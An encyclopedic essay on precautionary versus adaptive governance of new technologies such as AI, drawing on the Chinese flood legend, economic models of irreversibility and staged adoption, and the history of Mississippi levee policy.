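# Precaution and adaptive governance of fast-moving technology: the "build the channel, not the wall" debate

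## What precaution and adaptive governance mean

Governments often have to decide what to do about a new technology before anyone understands its risks. They can take precautions, which at its strictest means holding the technology back until its makers show that it is safe. Or they can practise adaptive governance, which lets the technology go ahead under rules that regulators monitor and expect to revise. Environmental and medical regulators have argued over this choice for decades, and people are now having the same argument about artificial intelligence (AI). "Build the channel, not the wall" is a slogan for the adaptive side. It has no known author, but the image comes from a Chinese flood legend.

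In the legend, a great flood covers the lands of Emperor Yao, whom tradition places around 2300 to 2200 BCE. Yao appoints a nobleman called Gun to control it, and Gun spends nine years building dykes. In one version, he steals from the gods a soil that grows by itself, so that the dykes rise with the water. They work well at first, but then grow too high and collapse, killing many people. Gun dies in exile or is executed, depending on the text. His son Yu takes over, deepens the channels, leads the water to the sea and later founds the Xia dynasty. Historians dispute whether the flood happened, and engineers on real rivers combine embankments with channels. Still, the growing soil illustrates the argument people draw from the story, that a barrier that holds for years and then gives way can do more harm than no barrier.

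### The precautionary principle

The wall in the slogan stands for the precautionary principle, versions of which differ considerably in how restrictive they are. The principle grew out of West German environmental policy in the 1970s, where it was called *Vorsorge*, roughly "care taken in advance". *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) traces it to the country's planning response to acid rain and North Sea pollution. By 1987 it had appeared in an international text, in which ministers meeting in London accepted that they might have to control the most dangerous substances entering the North Sea before "absolutely clear scientific evidence" had established a causal link.

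The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). It applies only to threats of "serious or irreversible damage", and it bars states from citing a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This is the weak form of the principle, which rules out one reason for delay but does not specify what a state should do. It also allows for differences in states' capabilities and does not assign the burden of proof.

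The *Wingspread Statement* drops those limits. It was signed by 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and activists at a 1998 conference of the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN) in Wisconsin. Under this strong form of precaution, any threat of harm to health or the environment is enough to call for precautionary measures, and whoever wants to carry out an activity has to prove it safe, rather than the public having to prove it dangerous. Kaivanto also quotes a stronger 2002 formulation that would stop an activity until scientific evidence shows that the damage "will not occur", which, read literally, demands more certainty than a criminal court needs to convict.

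The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) takes a position between those of Rio and Wingspread. It extended the principle beyond the environment, as CORDIS's *Communication on precautionary principle now adopted* (2000) reported. The official summary, EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, lists one use as withdrawing products likely to be hazardous when the data do not allow a complete evaluation of the risk. But under the Commission's conditions, measures should be proportionate, and officials should examine the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting and review each measure as new data arrive. Regulators may place the burden of proof on producers, but only case by case and "not as a general rule", according to edie's *EC defends precautionary principle but puts brakes on its unfettered use*.

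European precaution already includes a duty to review, which is half of what the channel-builders ask for. Its default is still wall-like, because a restriction stays while the science is inconclusive and the risk looks too high to impose on society. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2015) found no universally accepted definition of the principle, and reported that most experts do not think it calls for bans or a reversed burden of proof. Critics often treat the strong form as if it were the whole principle. In the Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), the American policy analyst Adam Thierer writes that innovation is "guilty until proven innocent" under almost all varieties of the principle, which describes Wingspread fairly but Rio poorly.

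### Acting too early and acting too late

A regulator who acts before the evidence is in can raise a false alarm, by restricting something safe, or miss a harm, by allowing something dangerous. Victims of a missed harm can complain, but people who lose out from a false alarm, such as patients who never receive a treatment because nobody developed it, usually do not know that they have lost anything. Thierer rests much of his case on these unseen losses.

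Waiting for better evidence can reduce both errors, but it also makes a technology harder to change, as David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life it is easy to change, but nobody knows which changes it needs. By the time its harms are plain, firms have invested, users depend on it and other systems have grown up around it, so change is slow and expensive. This is the Collingridge dilemma. Harvard's JOLT Digest restates it for AI: a legislature that moves early may discourage discovery, and one that moves late may find harm well under way and a new set of billionaires ready to capture the regulator. Collingridge advised favoring technologies and decisions that are cheap to correct if they turn out to be mistaken.

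The pacing problem is separate from Collingridge's dilemma, though writers often conflate them. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI policy, defines the pacing problem this way: technology often moves too quickly for laws and legal systems to adapt in time. A faster legislature would ease that problem but not Collingridge's dilemma, because it would still be writing laws before the technology's effects were understood. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), an article in an American law journal, goes further and disputes that rapid change calls for rapid lawmaking, a view it describes as "deeply intuitive, widely held, and often wrong".

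### Sunstein's objection

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised the most influential objection to strong precaution in *Laws of Fear* (2005) and earlier articles. He argues that restrictions carry risks too. A country that blocks nuclear power may burn more coal, and an agency that holds back new medicines leaves sick people without them. If any threat of harm is enough to forbid a course of action, the precautionary principle rules out every option, including restricting the technology and doing nothing. In Sunstein's view, the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others, for instance by fearing a vivid recent accident more than a familiar danger.

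The objection holds against a literal reading of the Wingspread statement. It is much weaker against the Rio Declaration, which mentions cost-effectiveness. Defenders of the principle have tried to specify how a workable version would avoid the objection.

The philosopher Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), uses proportionality to answer the objection that precaution leads to paralysis. He argues that a version of the principle has to specify how bad the harm must be, how good the evidence for it must be and which precaution follows. To be consistent, that version must not also forbid the precaution because of its side effects. Suppose that a speculative mechanism of harm is enough to justify banning a pesticide, and that an equally speculative mechanism links the ban to more malaria. That version would forbid the ban too, so its user has to demand better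 evidence or find a different precaution. Among the precautions that pass this test, Steel prefers the cheaper ones. His approach prevents the paralysis, but it also gives users some freedom to adjust the evidence standard until they get the answer they prefer.

Stephen Gardiner, also a philosopher, limits the principle to a narrow class of cases. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), he borrows John Rawls's conditions for when it is reasonable to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Decision-makers must lack reliable probabilities and care little about gains above the minimum that the safe option guarantees. The alternatives must include realistic outcomes that they cannot accept. Sunstein similarly accepts a precautionary principle for catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign probabilities. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he argues that it can be worth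 paying to keep options open when a harm cannot be undone.

Even Thierer accepts strict controls for catastrophic or irreversible harms, and he puts autonomous weapons in that class. The disagreement is therefore narrower than the rhetoric suggests, but Thierer still wants critics to demonstrate a risk by formal analysis before the state restricts anything, whereas Gardiner's principle is meant for cases where no such analysis is possible. Gardiner's condition about gains is also hard to meet for AI, because AI's advocates expect the gains to be enormous.

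### Adaptive governance and permissionless innovation

Adaptive governance comes from ecology. *Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management* (1978), by the Canadian ecologist C. S. Holling and colleagues, argued that managers of forests and fisheries cannot predict how an ecosystem will respond to a policy, so they should treat each one as an experiment, measure the results and adjust. Thomas Dietz, Elinor Ostrom and Paul Stern applied the idea to institutions in a 2003 article on governing shared resources.

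As a way of making rules it is a loop with four parts:

1. Somebody monitors the effects of the technology and of the rules.
2. A trigger, meaning an observable condition fixed in advance, tells everyone when the rules should change.
3. The rules then change, and they can become stricter or looser.
4. A named body has the duty and the legal power to make the change.

Fishery management is a simple example of the loop. Scientists survey the stock every year, and if it falls below a set level, the fisheries agency cuts the quota. For AI, the JOLT Digest proposes passing laws now that are structured like a decision tree, so that different provisions would take effect depending on what AI turns out to do.

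Few rules work this way. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) gives a political reason: agreement on a rule is hard to reach, so institutions protect the agreement by leaving the rule alone, even when evidence supports changing it. Thierer cites a 2017 Deloitte survey which found that 68 percent of American federal regulations had never been updated and 17 percent had been updated only once. Although the survey does not show how many needed updating, it does show that a legislature that only promises to revisit a rule will probably not do so. This is why the trigger and the responsible body belong in the definition.

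Thierer draws a different lesson from the same figures and argues for permissionless innovation, the view that governments should allow new technology by default and deal with harms after they appear, through lawsuits, product recalls and consumer protection law. People confuse it with adaptive governance because both value learning by doing, meaning what people can find out about a technology's risks only by developing or using it. The two also share vocabulary. Thierer (2022), in *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium*, recommends "soft law", meaning informal guidance and standards without legal force, and calls it iterative and experimental. A Lawfare essay says that "doing nothing may be the best option of all", but also recommends time limits on any technology law, which are a standard adaptive device.

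Permissionless innovation and adaptive governance differ in who has to act, and when. Permissionless innovation sets no trigger for revising the rules, and nobody has a duty to watch for harm before a victim complains. Adaptive governance plans its revisions in advance and funds the monitoring they depend on. It can also start strict and loosen later, which permissionless innovation excludes by definition.

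### Kaivanto's reconciliation

European industry groups have promoted an "innovation principle" since 2013 to balance precaution. Its weak form requires only that officials assess how a proposed rule would affect innovation. Kaivanto argues that this is compatible with weak precaution, because both amount to taking full account of the consequences of false alarms and missed harms.

The argument uses signal detection theory, a branch of statistics about deciding on noisy evidence. A regulator sees a score $x$ that tends to be higher when a technology is harmful. The quality of the science is $d'$, the distance between the average score of a harmful technology and that of a harmless one, in standard deviations. Let $R$ be the expected cost of a false alarm divided by the expected cost of a missed harm, with each cost weighted by how likely the technology is to be harmless or harmful. In the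 simplest case, with bell-shaped scores of equal spread, the regulator minimises expected cost by restricting whenever $x$ exceeds

$$x^* = \frac{\ln R}{d'} + \frac{d'}{2}.$$

Suppose that the expected loss from missing a harm is a hundred times that from a needless restriction, so that $R = 0.01$, and that the science is mediocre, with $d' = 1$. The threshold is then about −4.1, and even a harmless technology would score above it more than 99.99 percent of the time. The regulator might as well restrict at once, because waiting for another study of the same quality is pointless. This is Rio's rule against postponement, derived from expected losses. With the same $R$ but better science ($d' = 2$), about one harmless technology in ten would escape restriction. With $R = 0.5$ and $d' = 1$, about four in ten would, so the evidence can affect the decision. A very large $R$ leads to immediate permission.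 For intermediate values of $R$, Kaivanto recommends that regulators wait and monitor.

Kaivanto presents the regulatory sandbox as a way to stay in that middle range. A sandbox is a supervised, limited-scale trial under relaxed or tailored rules. Restricting the trial's length and size limits the damage from a missed harm while the regulator learns what $R$ is. Kaivanto thinks sandboxes can work for particular applications of general-purpose AI models but not for the models themselves.

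The reconciliation holds only while people are willing to trade the two costs against each other. The model does not apply to anyone who refuses to trade away a value such as nature or the freedom to invent, and the strong forms of both principles do conflict. Nor does the model settle the disagreement, because $R$ includes the probability of harm, which the parties already dispute. Kaivanto acknowledges a version of this problem. If the public does not trust the science at all, $d'$ is in effect zero, and each interest group restricts or permits according to its own guess about $R$.

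### Whether technology behaves like water

The slogan assumes that a technological transition resembles a flood. The comparison fits best when the technology spreads fast, arises in many places at once and passes no single point where somebody could stop it. The use of AI has these features to a fair degree. *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* (2024) describes how, with ChatGPT, AI went from an expert's tool to something everyone could play with.

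Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), who founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, push the image much further in *The future of AI is already written*. They liken humanity to "a roaring stream flowing into a valley" and argue that barriers can delay the stream but can't stop it from reaching the valley floor. Their main evidence is simultaneous invention. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult found the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886, an ocean apart, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone on the same day. They answer the obvious counterexamples by arguing that countries could restrict nuclear power because they could use coal and gas instead, and that one generation of restraint on human cloning proves little because cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage.

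Luke Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, replies that people invent technologies and can choose which to develop first. The Aztecs put wheels on toys but not on carts, and governments subsidised renewable energy for years before it could compete with coal. Drago also objects that the opposing claim has become impossible to refute, since its defenders can say that any technology people decline lacked a decisive advantage. On AI, Drago notes that few researchers meaningfully push the frontier. If so, the most capable models come from fairly few sources, even if their use is widespread.

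Other critics focus on who decides technology's course. Tess Doezema and Nina Frahm, in The New Atlantis' *How the State Built This AI Moment* (2023), reject the idea that law trails behind a runaway technology. Governments funded AI research, gave tax breaks to AI companies and wrote national strategies to speed adoption, and they can also choose not to promote AI. The AI Now Institute, in *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*, likewise argues that people should contest the narrative that AI's present course is inevitable. In the essay *Water Above the Ocean*, a self-described technological determinist responds to the water metaphor by noting that water also sits in lakes and glaciers, sometimes for a very long time, and that the route matters as well as the destination. For example, India and Canada both left British rule, but in India hundreds of thousands of people died in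 the process.

Barnett and colleagues argue persuasively that many inventions would have arrived without their inventors, but they do not show that governments cannot affect when a technology arrives or on what terms. They concede that "delaying or regulating its use may be possible", which covers nearly everything that precaution and adaptive governance try to do, apart from permanent bans. Their stream metaphor also differs from the legend, in which Yu chose where the water went rather than letting it find its own way down.

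### Adaptive by default, with extreme risks apart

*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions: From Climate to AI*, a working paper dated September 8, 2026, in a George Washington University series, tries to identify which approach should govern which risks. The programme for the series' public forum, the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *The Next Frontier*, lists Arden Rowell of the University of Illinois and Jonathan Wiener of Duke University as the paper's authors.

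Rowell and Wiener accept Sunstein's premise that regulation causes harms of its own, and they treat each rule, like each technology, as carrying both risks and opportunities. They recommend adaptive regulation, with periodic review and updating, as the default because information about a new technology is scarce at first and the technology keeps changing. Firms and users may also evade a rule or turn against it, so regulators should plan to cope with some harm as well as to prevent it.

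They handle extreme risks separately. A regulator should first specify the extreme outcome, then use scenario planning to imagine it before it happens. Extreme risks need this separate treatment because the loop's trigger, observed harm, is useless if the first harm observed is the catastrophe. Specifying the outcome is the hard step because people who disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe will also disagree about which of its risks belong outside the default.

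## What economic models say about acting before the risks are known

Since the 1970s, economists have studied a narrower version of this problem, which is what a government should do now about a risk it expects to understand better later. Their answers depend mostly on whether the harm can be undone and how people find out about it.

### Option value

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a stretch of wilderness that somebody could develop now or later. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would run through public forests. The government can put off the road and build it later, but it cannot get the forests back once it has felled them. Sparing the forests is therefore worth more than their expected benefits, because the government can act on what it learns before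 it decides. Economists call this extra value option value, or quasi-option value.

Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages make irreversible decisions too often. The argument for keeping options open is known as the irreversibility effect. It applies even to planners who are indifferent to risk and care only about the average outcome, because they can make better choices once they know more.

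### A worked example

Suppose full use of a technology yields 10 in each of two periods. There is a one-in-ten chance that the technology is harmful, in which case full use causes a permanent loss of 250. Without discounting, immediate full use yields 20 and has an expected loss of 25, so its net expected value is −5.

In learning by waiting, research instead settles the question by the end of the first period, whether or not anyone uses the technology. A one-period ban gives up the first 10, but there is a 90% chance that the technology proves safe and yields 10 in the second period, so the ban is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. A trial at one-tenth scale earns 1, carries an expected loss of 2.5 and leaves the same 9 for later, so it is worth 1 − 2.5 + 9 = 7.5, slightly less than the ban.

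Changing the possible loss to 150 in the same example illustrates Henry's point about averages. Immediate full use would then be worth 20 − 15 = 5 and would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, but the ban would still be worth more, at 9.

If the truth can be learned only through use (learning by doing), the regulator learns nothing from the ban. Full use in the second period would be worth 10 − 25 = −15, so the regulator refuses again and ends up with 0. A trial that reveals the truth is still worth 7.5, provided the regulator withdraws the technology if it finds harm.

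The trial loses its advantage if harm does not shrink with scale. An engineered pathogen, for example, might cause the full harm after a single escape. If even a one-tenth trial risks the whole loss of 250, it is worth 1 − 25 + 9 = −15, and the ban is the better choice even though it provides no information.

| | Waiting reveals the truth | Only use reveals the truth | Only use reveals the truth, and a small trial risks the whole loss |
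|---|---|---|---|
| Full use now | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| One-period ban | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| One-tenth trial | 7.5 | 7.5 | −15 |

This trial is worth running only if it would catch a harmful technology at least roughly two times in three. Suppose it would catch one only one time in ten. A clean result would then lower the probability of harm from 10 percent to about 9 percent, but full use in the second period makes sense only below about 4 percent. The regulator would refuse full use even after a clean result, so it would have accepted an expected loss of 1.5 without any effect on its decision.

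### Whether better science justifies earlier prevention

The regulator in the example cares only about average outcomes. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, dropped that assumption and studied a substance whose harm builds up with use, as carbon dioxide's does. They compared two societies facing the same risk, one that expects to learn nothing more about it and one that expects better science before its next decision. Economics would give the precautionary principle some support if the second society ought to use less of the substance now.

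The prospect of better science has two opposing effects on how much a society uses a risky technology today. A society that will know more later can match its later use to the actual danger, so it expects to be better off and can use more today. But it will also react more strongly to what it learns, for instance by using a lot after good news, which makes its future more variable. A society that prepares for variable futures will therefore use less today.

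Which effect is stronger depends on the utility function $v$, which describes how much satisfaction people get from consumption. Two properties of $v$ matter:

$$A = -\frac{v''}{v'}, \qquad P = -\frac{v'''}{v''}.$$

$A$ is absolute risk aversion. It measures how quickly an extra unit of consumption loses value as people get richer, and so how much they would pay to avoid a small gamble. $P$ is absolute prudence, which the economist Miles Kimball introduced in 1990. It measures how strongly people save in response to a future risk they cannot avoid. Gollier and colleagues proved that better science justifies less use now only if prudence is more than twice risk aversion, $P > 2A$.

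This condition is demanding. For the widely used utility function $v(c) = c^{1-\gamma}/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is relative risk aversion, $A = \gamma/c$ and $P = (\gamma+1)/c$, so the condition becomes $\gamma < 1$. Published estimates of $\gamma$ run from 0.1 to 100, according to Gollier and colleagues, and it would take a value of around 30 to explain why shares have returned so much more than safe bonds. In their numerical example with $\gamma = 0.5$, going from no information to a fairly informative signal cuts first-period use from 10 to 4. With $\gamma = 1$ the signal makes no difference, and with $\gamma = 2$ it increases use.

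These results leave out irreversibility. When Gollier and colleagues assume that nobody can remove the substance faster than it decays, use in the $\gamma = 0.5$ example falls from 10 to below 2. Here the irreversibility and prudence effects both reduce use. If prudence is too low, the two effects oppose each other, and use may rise or fall overall. Even $P > 2A$ guarantees earlier prevention only for a particular family of utility functions, or for risks that are small or have two possible outcomes.

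Economists still disagree about how general the irreversibility effect is. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, a later paper from the research institute Resources for the Future, suggests that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very reluctant to shift consumption between periods. Precautions can also be irreversible. A country that buys pollution controls and then learns that the pollution was harmless cannot get its money back. A ban that nobody revisits is similar, and the Deloitte survey of American regulations suggests that many rules are not revisited.

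A society with $\gamma = 2$, which does not satisfy $P > 2A$, might still restrict a dangerous substance severely, but a little less on hearing that a good study was under way. The condition therefore refutes the claim that the prospect of better evidence is always a reason to act sooner, but not the Rio Declaration's weaker claim that uncertainty is no excuse for delay.

### Slow adoption when time reveals the risk

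*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023; journal version 2024) applies the logic of waiting to technologies such as generative AI. In its model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster. If it does, the sectors using it suffer damage in proportion to its power, and some of them cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, and society learns this at the same rate however many sectors have switched.

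A sector should switch once

$$\alpha Q_N - Q_O > \mu\lambda\eta\left[\frac{Q_O}{\rho - g_O} + \frac{(\delta-\alpha)Q_N}{\rho - g_N}\right].$$

$Q_O$ and $Q_N$ are the quality of the old and new technologies, $g_O$ and $g_N$ are their growth rates, and $\rho$ is the discount rate. $\alpha$ is how well the new technology suits the sector, and $\delta$ is the damage it would do there. The left side is the gain from switching today. On the right, $\mu$ is the current probability that the technology is disastrous, and $\lambda$ is the yearly rate at which a disaster would arrive if it is. $\eta$ is the chance that the sector could not switch back, and the bracket is the lasting loss if it couldn't.

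Sectors with little potential for damage should therefore switch first, and the others should follow as $\mu$ falls. Under plausible conditions, adoption starts slowly and then accelerates. Acemoglu and Lensman give an example with a 20 percent initial probability of disaster, an average wait of 20 years before it strikes, and a 50 percent chance that a sector using the technology gets stuck with it. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6 percent a year and the old one at 2 percent. Much of the delay comes from slow learning. By Bayes' rule, 20 years without a disaster lower the probability of one only from 20 percent to about 8 percent.

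If the new technology grows at 3.8 percent, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons why faster progress calls for slower adoption. The first is that a more powerful technology does more damage if it goes wrong. The second is that when future output grows almost as fast as the planner discounts it, a few years' delay barely reduces its discounted total. The second reason makes sense for a planner with an infinite horizon, but it matters little to people who live through the delay.

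Firms that bear only part of the damage from a new technology adopt it too fast, and sometimes in the wrong order across sectors. AI-generated disinformation, for example, could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies. Acemoglu and Lensman show that if firms in every sector bear less than the full damage, a government can always improve on the free market by barring the technology from the most dangerous sectors until a set date. They call this a regulatory sandbox, although it is a list of permitted sectors and involves no supervised trial.

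### Faster adoption when use reveals the risk

Gans (2024; journal version 2025), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changed one assumption and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In this model, if AI is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of the economy that uses it, so a society that doesn't adopt AI learns nothing about its harms.

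Suppose first that a government can reverse adoption. Let $b$ be the benefit of full use in each period, $d$ the damage if AI is harmful, and $\mu$ the probability that it is. Full use in the first period reveals the truth, so without discounting it pays whenever

$$b - \mu d + (1-\mu)b > 0.$$

With $b = 10$ and $d = 100$, a planner who could not learn would adopt only if the probability of harm were below 10 percent. A planner who learns from use should accept a probability of up to about 18 percent, because use also provides information about the risk.

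When adoption is irreversible, the value of learning is proportional to $x(1-x)$, where $x$ is the share of the economy that adopts in the first period. Wider use makes harm more likely to be discovered, but it leaves fewer sectors that can still choose not to adopt. Planners who expect AI to do more good than harm should therefore adopt it more slowly. Mildly pessimistic planners, who would otherwise adopt nothing, may do better to adopt a little.

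Gans calls the alternative "lab learning" and thinks it works when a product behaves the same way in testing as in the market, as medicines and building materials mostly do. It works less well when people change their behaviour in response to the product. A laboratory test can show that an AI tutor gives correct answers, but not how it affects students' motivation once everyone has one. Gans also notes that countries can learn from one another's experience, so each has an incentive to let others go first.

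Whether Acemoglu and Lensman or Gans give better advice depends on the harm in question. Before the public gets an AI model, researchers can test whether it helps someone attack a computer network, but they can hardly measure its effect on employment. Gans's argument for speed also doesn't cover every harm that only use can reveal. In his economic model, damage is proportional to use, which excludes cases where even a small trial could be catastrophic.

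### Developers who disagree with the regulator

In the models so far, a single planner makes all the decisions. In practice, companies decide what to release, and they may think the risks are smaller than the regulator does. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models a developer who is more optimistic than society and bears little of the harm to others. The developer can release an algorithm to everyone at once or first test it on a limited group of users, in which case the results help determine whether the public gets it.

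Economists' usual remedy for harm to others is a tax equal to the harm. If the developer and society agreed about the risk, charging the developer for damage after it happened would be enough. But a developer who is more optimistic than society expects to pay little and releases the product anyway. The regulator could instead charge for expected damage in advance. The right tax is higher for more optimistic developers, so the regulator would need to know what each developer believes, and developers could pay less by pretending to be more pessimistic.

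Guerreiro and colleagues show that permissions work where these taxes fail. If the risk is low enough, the regulator allows full release. Otherwise it limits the number of users in the first period, looks at the results, and then approves the product or orders its withdrawal. The regulator can do this without knowing what the developer thinks. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as an example of a company limiting its own release to learn.

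This is a serious objection to permissionless innovation, which relies on lawsuits after harm occurs. Limited liability strengthens the objection, because companies do not pay for damage beyond a certain point. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that liability works well when developers know much more than regulators, the two mostly agree about the risk, and courts can enforce payment. They also measure welfare by society's beliefs, so a regulator who exaggerates a risk would be right, by their measure, to hold back a safe product.

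If nobody can reverse a release, they instead advise the regulator to approve or forbid the product at once, according to its expected net benefit. But they represent irreversibility by giving the second period no weight, which also removes any reason to learn. In Gans's model, a small irreversible release can still be worthwhile because most of the economy is not yet committed.

### Firms that know more than the regulator

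In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) studied a regulator who does not know what a firm will discover as it develops a technology, or how quickly. They looked for the rule that leaves society best off when the firm's learning takes the least favourable course. Under that rule, the firm pays a fixed fee and can then develop the technology without further tax, up to a hard quota.

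Because the firm pays no tax below the quota, it still responds to bad news. The firm is keener on development than society is, so if the news is bad enough to stop the firm, society would want to stop too. The quota protects against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism. As time passes without a disaster, a firm may become just confident enough to continue when a regulator with the same evidence would stop. Without a quota, society's potential losses from weak optimism have no limit. If the regulator is learning too, the quota should change, but only when the regulator's own beliefs change.

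### Technology speed limits

In the 2024 model, the firm learns only by developing the technology. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) adds learning by waiting. In its model, information can arrive as the technology grows, as time passes, or from the two together, as when a side effect appears only after years of wide use.

In the model, the technology is either good or bad. Its scale, $\ell$, which can stand for development or deployment, can never fall. Society's payoff $v$ increases with scale if the technology is good and decreases if it is bad. The firm's payoff is $g(v)$, where $g$ is an increasing convex function, so the firm is more willing to take risks than society. This covers both firms that escape part of the harm and firms that capture an outsized share of the gains. The firm always knows at least as much as the regulator.

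The regulator sets the limit in two steps:

1. It works out how fast it would expand the technology if it controlled the technology directly and had only its own information. This gives a scale $\bar\ell_t$ for each date $t$, which depends on what the regulator has learned by then.
2. It makes $\bar\ell_t$ a cap. The firm pays nothing at or below the cap and faces an unlimited penalty above it.

The cap can rise faster after good news, but bad news can at most freeze it, because scale cannot fall. This makes the speed limit less flexible than adaptive governance in general, which can also tighten rules on technology already in use.

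The worked example helps explain why this works. Suppose only use reveals the truth and the firm bears a fifth of any harm. The firm values immediate full use at 20 − 5 = 15 and would launch, although society expects to lose 5. The regulator would choose a one-tenth trial from the options in the example, so that becomes the first cap. Now suppose the firm has privately discovered that the technology is harmful. Even the trial would earn it 1 and cost it 5, so it holds back, and society avoids a loss that the regulator did not foresee.

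Koh and Sanguanmoo's first theorem generalises this. They prove that no other scheme of taxes, subsidies and limits gives society a better guarantee, whatever the firm may learn and however much it likes to gamble. One half of the proof is short. The firm might know nothing that the regulator does not, and then the regulator cannot do better than controlling the technology directly. The other half shows that society does at least as well when the firm knows more. Let $\Delta$ be the expected gain from choosing a lower scale over a higher one. Then

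$$\Delta_{\text{society}} \geq \frac{1}{g'(0)}\,\Delta_{\text{firm}},$$

where $g'(0)$ is positive. Whenever the firm gains by going slower than the cap allows, so does society. The theorem concerns the worst case, however. A regulator who had a good idea of what the firm was likely to learn might do better on average with a different rule.

The second theorem is about whether the regulator would stick to the plan. A plan is time-consistent if the regulator never reaches a point where some other plan would do at least as well in every possible case and better in some. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, when the technology has a finite number of possible scales, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent rule that offers the best guarantee. Any rule with that guarantee must impose the same cap and not penalise the firm for reaching it. A rule could still reward the firm for reaching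 the cap, but the regulator would later want to cancel the reward, because without it the firm would be more willing to stop early. Time-consistency matters because legislatures cannot easily bind their successors, and a firm that expects a rule to change may behave strategically.

Both theorems still hold if slowing down gives people time to make the technology safer as well as to learn about its risks. Koh and Sanguanmoo model this by letting a bad technology turn good at some rate, which may be lower at larger scales.

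The results depend on several strong assumptions, including that the technology is either good or bad, so that more of it is always better or always worse. This assumption rules out a technology that helps at small scale but does harm at large scale. The 2024 results extend to more than two states, according to Koh and Sanguanmoo, but the 2026 theorems cover only two.

Another assumption is that a technology's scale never falls. This is realistic for knowledge and for AI models that anyone can download, but less so for an online service that its owner can switch off. If a regulator can shrink a technology after bad news, there is less reason to hold it back beforehand.

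The cap must also be enforceable. If the penalty for exceeding it were a finite fine, a firm with enough appetite for risk would exceed the cap and pay the fine. The model has one firm and one regulator, so it leaves out competitors in countries without a cap.

Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how anyone would monitor them. A regulator cannot use the theorems to calculate a limit without first estimating the probability of harm. In the worked example, a regulator that put this probability at 3 percent instead of 10 percent would value immediate full use at 20 − 7.5 = 12.5, more than either the ban or the trial, and would set no limit.

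## River floods: levees, floodways and planned revision

A levee is a limit, and river engineers have to choose its height before they know how large the floods will be. They have made such choices for centuries, and some of their worst mistakes came from refusing to revise them. The slogan borrows its image from their work, so rivers are a natural place to test it.

### Levees only

In the 1850s American engineers disagreed about how to control floods on the lower Mississippi. In his *Report on the Overflows of the Delta of the Mississippi* (1852), the civil engineer Charles Ellet proposed levees, reservoirs on the tributaries, and outlets to take floodwater to the sea by other routes. Levees cut a river off from the low ground where its floods used to spread, and Ellet meant the reservoirs to replace some of that lost storage.

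Two army engineers, Andrew Humphreys and Henry Abbot, rejected outlets and reservoirs in an 1861 report that influenced American policy into the next century. Humphreys feared that an outlet might become the Mississippi's new main channel. The National Mississippi River Museum & Aquarium calls this an error, but the fear had some basis. In 1950 army engineers found that one outlet, the Atchafalaya River, would capture the Mississippi by about 1975 unless they intervened.

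The theory that made levees look like a permanent cure came from James Eads, a self-taught engineer. A river's discharge $Q$, the volume of water passing a point each second, is

$$Q = w \times d \times v,$$

where $w$ is its width, $d$ its depth and $v$ its speed. If levees make a flood narrower, the water has to become deeper or faster. Eads expected the faster current to scour the riverbed, so that the extra depth would come from below and the surface would fall. He had seen this work at the river's mouth, where he built jetties in the late 1870s and the current between them dug a channel 30 feet deep.

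Humphreys and Abbot disagreed with this theory because they believed the riverbed was hard clay. The Mississippi River Commission, which Congress created in 1879, drilled 83 holes and found no such clay, according to *Upon Their Shoulders* (Camillo and Pearcy, 2004), a history the commission published. That removed one objection to Eads's theory, but two of the commission's members raised another. They argued that the river doesn't reach the levees at low water, because levees stand on top of the banks, so levees could do little to deepen the low-water channel.

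Gauges then showed flood heights rising in 1882, 1883 and 1884. Some members blamed the levees and others blamed the closing of outlets. But most expected the problem to ease as the river deepened its bed, and they recommended higher levees in the meantime. They set no date by which the bed should have deepened, so gauge readings could not settle the argument.

Camillo and Pearcy dispute the usual story that the commission blindly adopted a "levees-only" policy in 1880. Its early plans covered only ordinary floods and left the Atchafalaya open. Through the 1880s, Congress let it spend money on levees only for the purpose of improving navigation. Its few allies in Congress wanted levees immediately and opposed more expensive methods. By the late 1890s, the commission was defending levees as the only structures it needed. Camillo and Pearcy are historians for the army engineers, so they have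 some reason to blame Congress, but the spending limits were written into law.

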